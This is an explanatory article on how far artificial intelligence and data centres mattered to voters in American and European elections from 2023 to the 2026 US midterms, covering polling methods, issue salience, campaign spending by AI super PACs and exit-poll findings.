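# AI as an Election Issue in the United States and Europe since 2023

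## What it means for AI to be an election issue

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a campaign issue in the United States and Europe since about 2023, the year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Some candidates have promised to regulate AI, and others to attract investment in it. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, the large computing sites that AI uses, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

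Observers dispute how much AI influenced voters' decisions. Newsweek counted the AI industry among the election's losers. Nine days later, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quoted the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who had asked people what drove their vote and found that AI came last, at 1%. Both accounts can be right, because people use "election issue" to mean several different things.

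### Opinion, salience, votes and fear of votes

Having an opinion about AI is the weakest sign that it is an election issue. Most people will say whether they are for or against something if a pollster asks, but their answer doesn't show how much it matters to them.

Salience is how much an issue matters to a voter, as distinct from which side the voter takes. It is always relative to other issues. Political scientists writing for the website Good Authority point out that people have limited time and attention, so an economic crisis can take immigration off voters' minds without changing their views on it. AI can likewise become less salient when a war starts or prices rise.

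Pollsters measure salience in several ways, which produce very different results. The most-important-problem question asks people to name the main problem facing the country in their own words. Critics cited by Good Authority object that some respondents name what they think other people worry about. An issue list asks people to rate or choose among issues the pollster names, and respondents can often rate every issue very important. An exit poll asks people who have just voted whom they chose and why. The format affects how important AI appears to be to voters. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on one issue list from October 2026, 35% of adults put AI among the most important issues for their vote, far above Buchanan's 1%.

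Changing a vote takes more than salience. The candidates have to differ on AI, the voter has to know that they do, and the difference has to outweigh party loyalty and everything else on the voter's mind. (An issue can also move a vote by bringing out someone who would have stayed at home.) It seems obvious that people who call an issue important will vote on it, but the evidence is weak. Leeper and Robison, in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, tested the idea on eight surveys of American presidential elections between 1980 and 2008. For each issue they worked out which candidate stood closer to the voter:

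|voter − Democrat| − |voter − Republican|

Each term is a position on the survey's scale, and a higher result means the voter stood nearer the Republican. Each candidate's position is the average of where the whole sample placed that candidate, so that a voter who wrongly believed a favourite agreed with them would not distort the result. If importance matters, this distance should predict the vote better among people who rate the issue important. It did so to a statistically significant degree in 8 of 48 cases, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

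Leeper and Robison then ran an experiment in which they showed 743 Americans five pairs of invented presidential candidates, whose parties, backgrounds and positions on five issues varied at random. The respondents had said a week earlier how important each issue was to them. Considering an issue important did not significantly increase the effect of a candidate's position on respondents' choices for any of the five issues. Party mattered far more, as candidates were about 22 percentage points more likely to win over respondents from their own party than respondents from the other party. Neither study asked about AI, and researchers or survey designers chose the issues in both, so the studies could have missed what a given respondent cared about most. They are still a good reason not to treat a poll in which 35% call AI important as evidence that 35% voted based on it.

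Finally, politicians can act on how they expect voters to react at the next election, which political scientists call anticipatory representation. Two governors up for re-election in 2026, the Republican Greg Abbott of Texas and the Democrat Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, may be an example. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser whom Mills quotes, noticed that both grew more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public resistance but had not seen the governors' private polling, so the motive is a guess. The politicians may also be guessing what voters think. Butler, Walgrave and colleagues found that politicians judge public opinion more accurately on issues they think matter to voters, but not necessarily on those that actually do.

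A voter can have opinions about AI that affect neither her vote nor her representative's position. Ruth, an invented example, is a pharmacy technician in a small Pennsylvania town. She thinks companies are developing AI too fast, and she opposes the data centre that a developer wants to build two miles from her house. But when a pollster asks her to name the country's main problem, she says grocery prices. In November she votes for the Republican congressman, as she always has, because she trusts him on taxes, even though he welcomes the data centre. His seat is safe and nobody has complained to him, so he sees no reason to change his position.

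Suppose instead that Ruth and two hundred neighbours fill a township meeting, and the congressman, worried about a challenger from his own party, drops his support for the project's tax break. Policy has changed, even though Ruth still ranks grocery prices first and still votes for him. According to Good Authority, issue publics, political scientists' term for small groups who care intensely about one topic, write letters, protest, donate and turn out, and can shape policy on a question that changes few votes overall.

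### What "AI" covers in a campaign

A candidate who talks about AI may mean any of at least five things. Most of them appear in *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a candidate guide from the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that wants tighter AI rules.

- AI risk is serious harm from advanced AI systems themselves, such as loss of human control or catastrophic misuse. The guide's remedies include compulsory testing before a company releases a system, independent audits, and legal protection for employees who speak out.
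- Jobs covers the replacement of workers and the loss of entry-level posts. Here the guide proposes retraining schemes, and tax breaks for companies that keep their staff.
- Data centres and electricity bills is the most local of the five. Opponents object to higher power prices, water use, noise or the loss of land. Abigail Spanberger won the 2025 race for governor of Virginia after linking high utility bills to a demand that data centres "pay their fair share", as GZERO Media recounts.
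- Child safety concerns chatbots that foster dependence in young users or encourage self-harm. The usual proposals are design standards and a right to sue the maker.
- Control of technology companies is about who decides: how much power a few firms and their owners should have, and whether politicians should take their money.

These matters call for different laws, often from different levels of government. A town can refuse a building permit, and a state can change what a data centre pays for power, but neither step requires anyone to test an AI model. If a town bans a data centre, the developer may simply build it in the next county. Someone who fears the loss of human control over AI might accept a data centre nearby if the models inside it had passed a safety test. Residents who sign a petition against that data centre may use a chatbot every day and worry only about their electricity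 bills.

Political coalitions also differ from one AI issue to another. When Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), the two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Party predicted a member's stance only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Even that divide looks less firm among the public. The essay *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), which treats data centres, job losses and wider economic risks as separate problems, reports that progressives and Trump supporters are on the same side in local fights against data centres.

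Campaigns have good reason to combine different grievances. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) describes an advertisement by Paige Cognetti, a Democratic House candidate in Pennsylvania, that recalled earlier companies which had "left us with their mess to clean up". The line appeals both to voters who dislike data centers and to those who dislike big companies. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews ran against "Data Center Darline", a nickname for the Republican senator that linked a building project, the cost of living and loyalty to President Trump.

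Voters may also blur data centres with AI in general. In a discussion reported by Mills, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued that wider anxiety about AI coloured how people saw data centres, but that it was wrong to dismiss their complaints about bills and water as irrational. People in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. If Persily is right, some votes against data centres are partly votes about AI in general, but election results don't show whether people voted over electricity bills or out of dread of the technology.

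### How American elections work

Americans elect all 435 members of the House of Representatives every two years, along with about a third of the 100 senators, who serve six-year terms. Elections halfway through a president's four-year term are called midterms, and most states also elect a governor then. The candidate with the most votes in a district wins its House seat, and the winner is nearly always a Democrat or a Republican, so a voter who cares about AI has to weigh a candidate's position on it together with their positions on everything else.

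Before the general election, voters pick each party's candidate in a primary. Some states add a runoff if nobody wins a majority. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) reports that in Texas in 2026, Trump backed Ken Paxton against the sitting senator, John Cornyn, in the Republican runoff, and Paxton then lost the general election to the Democrat James Talarico. Far fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections. In a safe seat, where one party is sure to win, the primary decides who takes the seat. Candidates in a primary also share a party label, which leaves more room for a single issue to separate them. An issue can matter for a different reason in a competitive race, one that independent raters judge either side could win, because a small shift in votes can change the result.

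The United States has no national referendum, but many states and towns put questions to voters directly through ballot measures. In November 2026 Edgewater, Florida, voted to write a data centre ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, set conditions for data centre operators that want tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). A ballot measure is good evidence of what people who vote think about the question but poor evidence of salience, since someone already at the polling station to choose a governor can answer one more question with no extra effort. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that data centre rules were absent from most ballots, though the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had included hard-line stances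 on them in their platforms.

An individual could give a federal candidate no more than $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle. Because of two court decisions in 2010, a super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited sums. It may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, so its advertising for or against a candidate counts as independent expenditure. Super PACs also pay more than candidates for television time, because stations must offer candidates their lowest rates in the weeks before a vote. Talarico used that discount to answer outside groups in a Senate race that drew nearly $590 million of advertising, Newsroom America reported. A super PAC's advertisements need not mention the issue its donors care about. Heavy spending by the AI industry or its critics is therefore evidence about donors, and only indirectly about voters.

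### How European elections differ

In European Parliament elections, voters in each member state choose among party lists, and parties receive seats roughly in proportion to their votes. The Netherlands elects its own parliament the same way, and about 0.7% of the national vote is enough to win one of the 150 seats. A party devoted to one issue can therefore enter parliament with a level of support that would win it no seats in the United States. Germany combines local constituencies with party lists and, with some exceptions, excludes parties that receive less than 5% of the vote. Britain elects its House of Commons from single-member constituencies, much as Americans elect the House, but British parties choose their own candidates and rarely hold anything like an open primary.

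European parties usually publish a manifesto before an election, and it carries more weight than an American party platform, which individual candidates are free to ignore. By convention, the House of Lords, Britain's unelected upper chamber, does not block a bill that the governing party promised in its manifesto. A sentence about AI in a manifesto is therefore a fair guide to what a government may do, though voters may not have read it.

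Nobody in Britain or France could legally run a campaign on the scale of an American super PAC, so the lack of one over AI is a poor measure of how much people there care about the issue. In Britain's 2024 general election, the national spending cap for a party was £54,010 for each constituency it contested, or about £34 million if it stood everywhere in Great Britain. British law also limits spending by outside groups and bans paid political advertising on television. France caps campaign spending and bans corporate donations. Germany does not cap spending, while the Netherlands limits what each donor may give a party to €100,000 a year. Elections to the European Parliament also follow national rules.

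### The elections covered

The table includes two state elections from 2025 because Fortune (2025) attributed Democratic victories in them partly to anger over household electricity bills, which voters had begun to connect with data centres. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the Democrats gained seven Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, bringing them to at least 54, and won about 255 House seats by an Associated Press estimate.

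| Date | Election | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6–9 June 2024 | European Parliament | The centre-right European People's Party remained the largest group |
| 4 July 2024 | UK general election | Labour won a large majority and replaced the Conservatives in government |
| 5 November 2024 | US president and Congress | Donald Trump won the presidency; Republicans took the Senate and held the House |
| 23 February 2025 | German federal election | The centre-right CDU/CSU came first |
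| 29 October 2025 | Dutch general election | The centrist liberal party D66 narrowly came first |
| 4 November 2025 | Governors of Virginia and New Jersey | Democrats won both |
| 3 November 2026 | US midterms | Democrats won control of the House and the Senate |

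## Five views on whether AI matters in elections

In the last week before the 2026 midterms, people who lobby on AI were arguing about whether it was a big issue in the election. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Was this the AI election?* (2026), groups that campaign for AI safety insisted it was, and released new advertisements almost daily. Industry-backed groups replied that people didn't hate AI enough to change their votes, and that the safety groups were trying to take credit for victories that had other causes. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since a politician who believes the issue wins votes is easier to persuade to regulate AI.

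Pollsters, reporters, campaigners, donors and political scientists have defended at least five positions on whether AI matters in elections, and some people hold two of them at once.

### People dislike AI but vote on other things

Brent Buchanan, who put AI at 1% among the reasons for people's votes, doesn't think voters like it. After the election he also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, and people placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers, as Mills reports. His claim is about priorities. In August, in Cygnal's *Poll* (2026), a monthly survey by the firm he runs, more than twice as many voters expected new data centres to harm the country as to help it, yet inflation and the economy led their priorities for Congress by 11 points. "People do not need a white paper to understand their electric bill," Buchanan said at the time.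 On this account a data centre angers people as one more cost in a year of high costs. (Cygnal lists among its clients Greg Abbott, the Texas governor who lost in November to a Democrat promising to halt new data centre approvals.)

On this view, a voter has one vote in each race, and bigger grievances had usually decided it already. A quarter of the voters in Cygnal's August survey said they were backing a Democrat for Congress specifically to oppose Trump. Some of them probably hated data centres too, but they would have voted the same way if none had been built. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Alex Lundry (2026) notes that voters in the NBC News exit poll put corruption, the cost of living, the war in Iran and immigration enforcement well ahead of AI and data centres. He concluded that "this wasn't an AI election", even though he had built an online tracker of local votes on data centres and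 so had good reason to play them up.

The election results offer some support for the view that AI moved few votes. Grossmann (2026), in *Turnout and the uniform partisan swing*, found that Democrats gained ground nearly everywhere and that few politicians did much better or worse than their party. If candidates' stances on AI had moved many votes, the Democrats most critical of data centres and the Republicans most supportive of them should have done noticeably better or worse than others in their parties.

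Some people who want strict AI laws accept all this. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, had spent the autumn calling the president's opposition to AI rules terrible policy. But the morning after the election, he wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

### Data centres and electricity bills move votes

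Lundry's explanation of the midterms also provides much of the case for the opposite view. He calls 2026 an affordability election in which data centres were the part that voters could see. "You can't vote down grocery prices," he writes, but a town can vote down a data centre site next to a housing estate, and people who expect it to raise their power bills have good reason to do so.

A candidate can use the same anger by tying an opponent to the site. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won Ohio's Senate seat, ran advertisements calling the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Lundry cites reports of an August memo in which the Republicans' Senate campaign committee called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The memo is better evidence than a Democrat's boast, because strategists have little reason to overstate the strength of the other side's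 message in a memo. It shows what Republicans feared, but it doesn't measure how many votes Husted lost over data centres.

The day after the vote, Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, made a broader case in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026). Garofalo concedes that "No one thing decides an election". High prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party all pointed to a Democratic win. But few people had predicted its scale, above all in the states, where Democrats took at least five governorships from Republicans. Garofalo thinks the local revolts against data centres were the warning that forecasters missed. But forecasts can go wrong for many reasons, and an underestimate of Democratic turnout would explain the surprise just as well.

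Much of the press agreed with Garofalo. In Time, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credited anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) took the surprise Democratic win in one House seat, New Jersey's 2nd district, as a sign of data centres' effect across the country. Even Reason, a libertarian magazine that dislikes building restrictions, came to agree. Its article *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relied on exit polls in which most voters called the issue important to their vote.

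Merchant, who called data centres "the only entity that may have fared worse than Republicans", pointed to the campaigns as well as the voters. According to an analysis he cites, Democrats in more than 130 races for federal office or governor had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so the number suggests that many professionals independently judged the issue worth the money. (They could also have been copying one another.)

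Newsweek looked for an effect of AI in the election results. When it published its count the day after the election, 15 House Republicans had lost their seats, and 13 of them had records in favour of AI. The count doesn't show that those records contributed to their defeats, because Republicans in Congress tend to favour data centres, and a bad year for the party unseats Republicans of every kind. To isolate the effect of AI, one would have to compare Republicans who favoured it with Republicans who didn't, in seats that were equally hard to hold.

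This view also covers jobs, though the evidence on them is thinner. GZERO Media predicted before the midterms that AI would become a "kitchen-table issue", affecting prices and work as well as political power. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found that 79% of voters were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, and that the same share worried about openings for young people. The firm added that voters didn't see the losses as an immediate threat. That may be why candidates found it easier to campaign on electricity, since voters already see its cost in their monthly bills.

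### Safety rules win votes, or at least lose none

Public First, a network of super PACs with significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards on AI. It called the midterm results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Its position could mean that candidates gain votes by promising to regulate AI or, more modestly, that the promise doesn't lose them votes, so politicians who already favour regulation needn't be afraid to say so.

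Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) use polls to make their case in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*. They cite a survey in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". The share who thought this almost certain was 17% among both Trump's voters and Kamala Harris's. In another poll, 65% of swing voters believed that AI executives who warn of danger are telling the truth. If fear of AI is equally common among both candidates' voters, a candidate who promises safety rules would offend few supporters, and a president who mocks the fear insults some of his own.

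The earlier essay *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* urged "enterprising candidates, of either political party" to take up opposition to AI's harms. It cited a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy.

Polls like these support the modest claim well, but they support the bold one much less, because they measure what voters think about AI rather than how much the issue matters to them.

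The best-known test of whether AI matters in elections was the 2026 congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Bores became the main target of the AI industry's campaign spending and lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the district's voters could not reject or reward that position by choosing one man over the other.

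Public First's verdict on the general election has a similar weakness. Stan notes that, in a count of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If the losses of the Republicans the industry backed were a judgment on AI policy, so were the losses of those Public First backed. Both groups more likely lost because they were Republicans.

### One national rulebook, with money behind it

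Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws such as New York's, an approach known as preemption. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. President Trump, who isn't part of the network, made the argument for speed more bluntly than any donor. When the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, he denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that he said pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

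Supporters of a single national AI rulebook argue that a strict law in one large state can bind developers everywhere, because they offer the same model in every state. They also say that fifty different laws would slow American firms but not their Chinese rivals. They expect voters who put the economy first to reward politicians who bring investment and jobs.

Some of the industry's critics and doubters partly agree. In the post-election webinar that Mills covered, the Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo said that some parts of the country want economic development and that banning data centres across America would be a mistake. Buchanan thinks the projects nearest to people can earn support "when the benefits are visible and the commitments are real". But neither man described the voters of 2026 as enthusiastic, and in Cygnal's August survey only 19% expected new data centres to be good for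 the country.

A national standard can be popular, depending on what it contains. According to Briefly's *Longtime Trump Pollster Reveals Ugly Forecast for Republicans Heading Into 2026*, the Republican firm FabrizioWard advised the party to back national rules protecting children from AI or risk electoral damage. More than 80% of the voters it polled supported a national law putting duties on AI companies. Leading the Future also talks of national rules, but it wants light regulation. Voters who support a national law may want a strict one, so the poll is weak evidence of support for the network's programme.

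However, the donors' plan can work even if the public disagrees with them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the plan to Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. A group raises far more money than any single race requires and makes sure politicians know it. It spends heavily against a prominent opponent, on any subject that will hurt, and gives generously to friends in both parties. Other legislators then have to consider whether supporting a bill the donors dislike is worth facing millions of dollars of hostile advertising. If the threat works, the group can leave most of its money unspent.

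By the autumn this plan was in trouble. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the main super PAC received no new donations in the quarter before the election. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What politicians expect of voters

Anticipatory representation, a term that the political scientist Jane Mansbridge introduced in 2003, can occur when a politician thinks an opponent could use AI as an issue, even if no one has yet based a vote on it. Ignoring a grievance is also riskier for a governor than appeasing it. A governor may lose office by ignoring one that turns out to matter, while the main risks of appeasing one that doesn't are some wasted effort and complaints from a few developers.

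Someone can think that AI decided few votes and still think that the election mattered a great deal for AI, as Hashim does. "Their votes, however, will decide what happens to AI," he wrote of midterm voters. He expected new governors to restrict data centre construction, and quoted a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the new capacity planned in the United States. Technology shares fell that same week because investors feared that construction would slow.

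His colleagues Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that in 2028 voters will "judge whether politicians were able to do anything about it", and that the party in control of Congress will get most of the scrutiny. They think this pressure will split the Democrats, who won in 2026 with many kinds of candidate and little agreement on AI. Before that election, Congressman Greg Casar promised that if Democrats won the House, they would summon the heads of AI companies to Congress.

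Of the two governors whom Mamo saw growing more sceptical of data centres, Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Two cases can't settle whether becoming more sceptical helps, but they illustrate why the theory is hard to refute. A politician who changes position might be frightened of voters, persuaded by the arguments or listening to a donor, and an outside observer couldn't tell which.

### Where the five views disagree

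**How many voters put AI first.** There is little dispute that very few voters consider AI their top issue. When the New York Times and Siena asked an open-ended question about people's most important issue, fewer than 0.5% said AI or data centres, according to Hashim and colleagues. People disagree more about whether an issue has to come first to matter. In the NBC exit poll that Lundry cites, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and a factor that ranks fifth for most people could still tip a close race.

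But such answers depend on how the question is worded, because many people will say an issue influenced their vote if the question assumes that it did. Lundry describes an experiment by the polling firm TrueDot.ai, in a survey that OpenAI paid for. The firm asked half the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes.

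**Whether data centres changed results.** Grossmann found that the swing was nearly uniform, which is evidence against the idea that individual candidates won or lost on the issue. It is weaker evidence about whether the issue helped the Democrats as a whole. If they campaigned against data centres in more than a hundred races, and national news carried the message everywhere else, the issue could have raised support for all their candidates by a similar amount without producing outliers.

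It's also unclear whether AI as an issue would mainly make people switch sides or change who votes. *Turnout or persuasion?* (Bronner, 2026) used a statistical model of 13 Senate races and estimated that about 70% of the Democrats' gain since the 2024 presidential election came from changes in who voted, and about a fifth from people switching sides. This fits poorly with the idea that angry homeowners are deserting the Republicans in large numbers. It is consistent with Republicans who dislike data centres staying at home, but also with Republicans who dislike high prices doing so. Switching made up a third or more of the gain in Texas and South Carolina, where candidates attacked data centres hard, and also in Georgia, another centre of the building boom. However, those states differ from the rest in too many other ways for the pattern to prove much.

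**Did AI risk motivate voters?** Public First needs voters to care about the dangers of AI, whereas campaigners against data centres can win support over electricity bills alone. In TrueDot's survey, the most common worry about data centres was higher electricity bills (23%), while 15% named harms from AI. More respondents said their vote had been affected by politicians who "aren't listening" (28%) than by the data centres themselves (23%).

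Evidence on where opponents of data centres live is mixed as to whether they object to AI itself or to local effects. Cygnal found that opposition had grown most among groups such as suburban women and Midwesterners, rather than among those living closest to construction. Noise and lost farmland are hard to square with that pattern. Power bills could explain it, because a large new customer can raise prices across a region, and so could a general dislike of AI. But in a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split evenly on data centres in the country at large, while 65% opposed one in their own town. People who mainly feared AI would have less reason to mind where a data centre was built.

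Mamo suspects that it is a mistake to look for a single cause. The voters he heard felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", and weren't angry about any one thing that AI had done.

**Whether money persuades or deters.** Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told him the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" and were avoiding attention. A defender of the donors could answer that spending on safe seats makes sense, since the candidate is sure to win and may remember who helped.

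Election results can't show which of the two views is right, because deterrence works on people who already hold office, and its successes would be bills that nobody introduced. A legislator considering such a bill could focus on the fact that the sponsor of a bill in New York faced millions of dollars in attack spending and lost, or on the fact that the seat went to another supporter of AI safety and Public First had outspent the attackers.

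**Whether Europe differs.** Nearly everyone in this debate is discussing American campaigns, but each view also implies something about European ones. If AI matters only through concrete costs, it should become an issue where data centres compete with households for power, and hardly feature in national debates elsewhere. If campaign money deters politicians from regulating AI, European politicians should be freer to do so, since most of them face nothing like a super PAC. Proportional systems also allow a harder test of whether AI safety wins votes. If fear of AI is as strong as the polls suggest, a Dutch party that campaigned on AI risk alone should be able to enter parliament. The view that politicians act in anticipation of the next election should apply most readily to Europe, because politicians everywhere worry about elections, though a party leader writing a manifesto may worry about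 different voters from those who concern a congressman facing a primary.

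## What surveys show about AI as a reason for voting

Polls from the 2026 midterm campaign can support almost any view of how much AI mattered to voters. When Gallup asked an open question about the country's problems, about 1% of Americans or fewer named technology. In a survey that offered fifteen issues, 3% picked data centres as the most important one in their vote. By contrast, 56% in the exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Much of the disagreement over whether 2026 was an AI election comes from people treating answers to these different questions as interchangeable.

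### In voters' own words

For about eighty years Gallup has asked Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Its staff sort the answers into nearly fifty categories, and worries about AI belong under "Advancement of computers/technology". For the July survey, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,200 adults, at least 80% of them on mobile phones, and Gallup weighted the sample to match the population on age, education, party and several other traits (Gallup, 2026).

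The technology category never rose above 1% between January and September 2026. The table combines the July release with the *Most Important Problem* page, which Gallup updates every month.

| % naming it in 2026 | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of computers/technology | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 |
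| High cost of living/inflation | 11 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| The government/poor leadership | 32 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 28 | 25 | 30 |
| War in the Middle East | 1 | <0.5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

In a sample of 1,200, half a percent is six people, so the 1% in August and September may be the start of a rise but could also come from a few extra answers. Gallup counts more than one answer from each person, and in July the answers added up to 133%, or about four for every three people. Even as a second answer, AI was rare. Between 24% and 44% of people have named some kind of economic problem in every month since January 2023.

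Answers to the question change quickly when new worries arise. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February to 8% in April, presumably because of the war in Iran. If AI had alarmed people in the same way, the figure for technology would probably have risen too. The New York Times and Siena's open question produced an equally low figure.

Some AI voters may be hiding in other rows. A man who complains that a data centre has pushed up his electricity bill could end up under the cost of living, fuel prices or energy, and a woman who expects a chatbot to take her job could end up under unemployment. Reason makes a related argument, that anger about data centres feeds a wider anger about prices. Most of these hiding places are small, though. Unemployment drew between 1% and 3% in these months, and energy never more than 1%. Only the cost of living could conceal a large number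 of people who were really thinking of data centres, and no one can tell from the published table how many it does. (The technology row may also include people whose complaint is about something else, such as social media.)

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien raised a more basic objection in *On the salience of political issues* (2005), arguing that the most-important-problem question mixes up how important an issue is to people with how much of a problem they currently think it is. A voter may care a great deal about national defence but never mention it in peacetime, because nothing seems to be going wrong. When unemployment rises, more people name the economy, but they don't necessarily care about it more than before.

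Wlezien's point applies well to AI. Someone might believe that AI will shape her children's lives more than anything a government does about petrol prices, and still name petrol prices because they are hurting her now. AI's low score on the open question is therefore weak evidence that Americans think it unimportant. It is better evidence that few of them saw AI as the country's most pressing problem in 2026, and challengers usually hope to campaign on pressing problems.

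### Choosing from a list

People who would never bring up AI themselves may still choose it when a pollster reads it out. How many do so depends largely on whether they must give up another issue to choose it.

Some surveys ask respondents to rate each issue separately. In April 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,103 adults whether each of a series of things was "a very big problem" for the country, and most of the top-ranked problems were economic (Shepard, 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*). Gallup asked about voters' priorities in the autumn. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported five days before the election that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran ranked highest.

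Saad also found that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. People whose party is out of power may call nearly everything important because they are unhappy about nearly everything, so a rise in the importance of AI among Democrats could reflect that general unhappiness. The October list on which 35% of adults put AI among the most important issues for their vote also let people choose AI without giving up any other issue, so it has the same weakness.

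When people can choose only one issue, far fewer choose AI. In an October 2026 NBC News poll cited by Reason, 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. Lundry reports that TrueDot.ai also found 3% when it asked 1,952 registered voters about the most important issue in their vote, with data centres ranking 14th out of 15. OpenAI sponsored the TrueDot.ai survey and had an obvious interest in a small number, but the figure is easier to believe because NBC, which had no such interest, got the same result.

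Reason responded to the 3% figure by arguing that nobody would have picked data centres in 2024. That is a fair point, and polling by Navigator, a progressive research project, also shows growth. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December 2025. AI was still "nowhere near kitchen table issues" such as the cost of living and jobs. Navigator's comparison is more useful than most because the same pollster took both readings. Comparing Navigator's 16% with NBC's 3% doesn't show a trend, because Navigator asked what government should do and NBC asked about the single biggest issue.

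TrueDot also found that more than three times as many people wanted the government to prioritise data centres as had treated them as the main issue in their vote. When the firm asked what Washington should prioritise in 2027, 10% picked data centres, against 38% for the economy and 27% for grocery costs.

An issue can score low when voters have to choose their top priorities and still matter to an election, because they would punish a side that got it wrong. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), voters in contested districts named a first and a second priority for Congress. Over four rounds, from February 2025 to February 2026, education never got more than 4%, and abortion never more than 3%. Even so, a candidate who promised to close schools would probably lose votes.

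### Asking people who have just voted

The November 2025 elections for governor in Virginia and New Jersey, where electricity bills were a major campaign issue, were an early chance to ask voters whether they had data centres in mind when they voted. The day after the vote, Fortune (2025) acknowledged that no exit poll had yet made this clear.

New Jersey voters, however, did answer a question about electricity, and about six in ten said its cost was "a major problem" where they lived. Those voters split roughly evenly between the Democrat, Mikie Sherrill, and the Republican, Jack Ciattarelli, according to Good Morning America (2025). Sherrill, who had promised to freeze electricity rates, won the state by more than ten points, so voters who called the cost a major problem were less likely than others to support her.

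An even split among people angry about electricity may have been a good result for a Democrat. Democrats had governed New Jersey for eight years, and people unhappy about money tend to turn against whoever is in office. Ciattarelli won nearly six in ten voters who rated the state's economy not so good or poor. The even split therefore doesn't mean that her promise failed, but it makes it hard to argue from the exit poll that anger over bills elected her.

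By 2026 the exit poll included a question about data centres. The figures that journalists have quoted from NBC, CBS and the Associated Press (AP) almost certainly come from one survey, although Lundry counts three Election Day surveys. The research company SSRS ran a single Voter Poll for the AP and the main television networks (SSRS, 2026). In the previous year's version, the news organisations wrote the questionnaire together, and each could put its own name on the results (SSRS, 2025). The AP's report that about one in four voters called AI and data centres crucial therefore doesn't confirm NBC's figure of 23%. Nor do NBC and CBS confirm each other when both report that 76% opposed a data centre in their community.

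PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that the survey covered about 80,000 voters in all fifty states, so chance is unlikely to have distorted the national figures much, but the answers are harder to interpret. AI and data centres were a "crucial" factor in the vote for Congress for 23% of voters and a major factor for another 33%, a total of 56%. In the same poll, 90% called government corruption crucial or major, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. The five shares add up to 382%, which means the average voter called nearly four of these five issues crucial or major. These answers therefore can't mean that each issue decided their vote.

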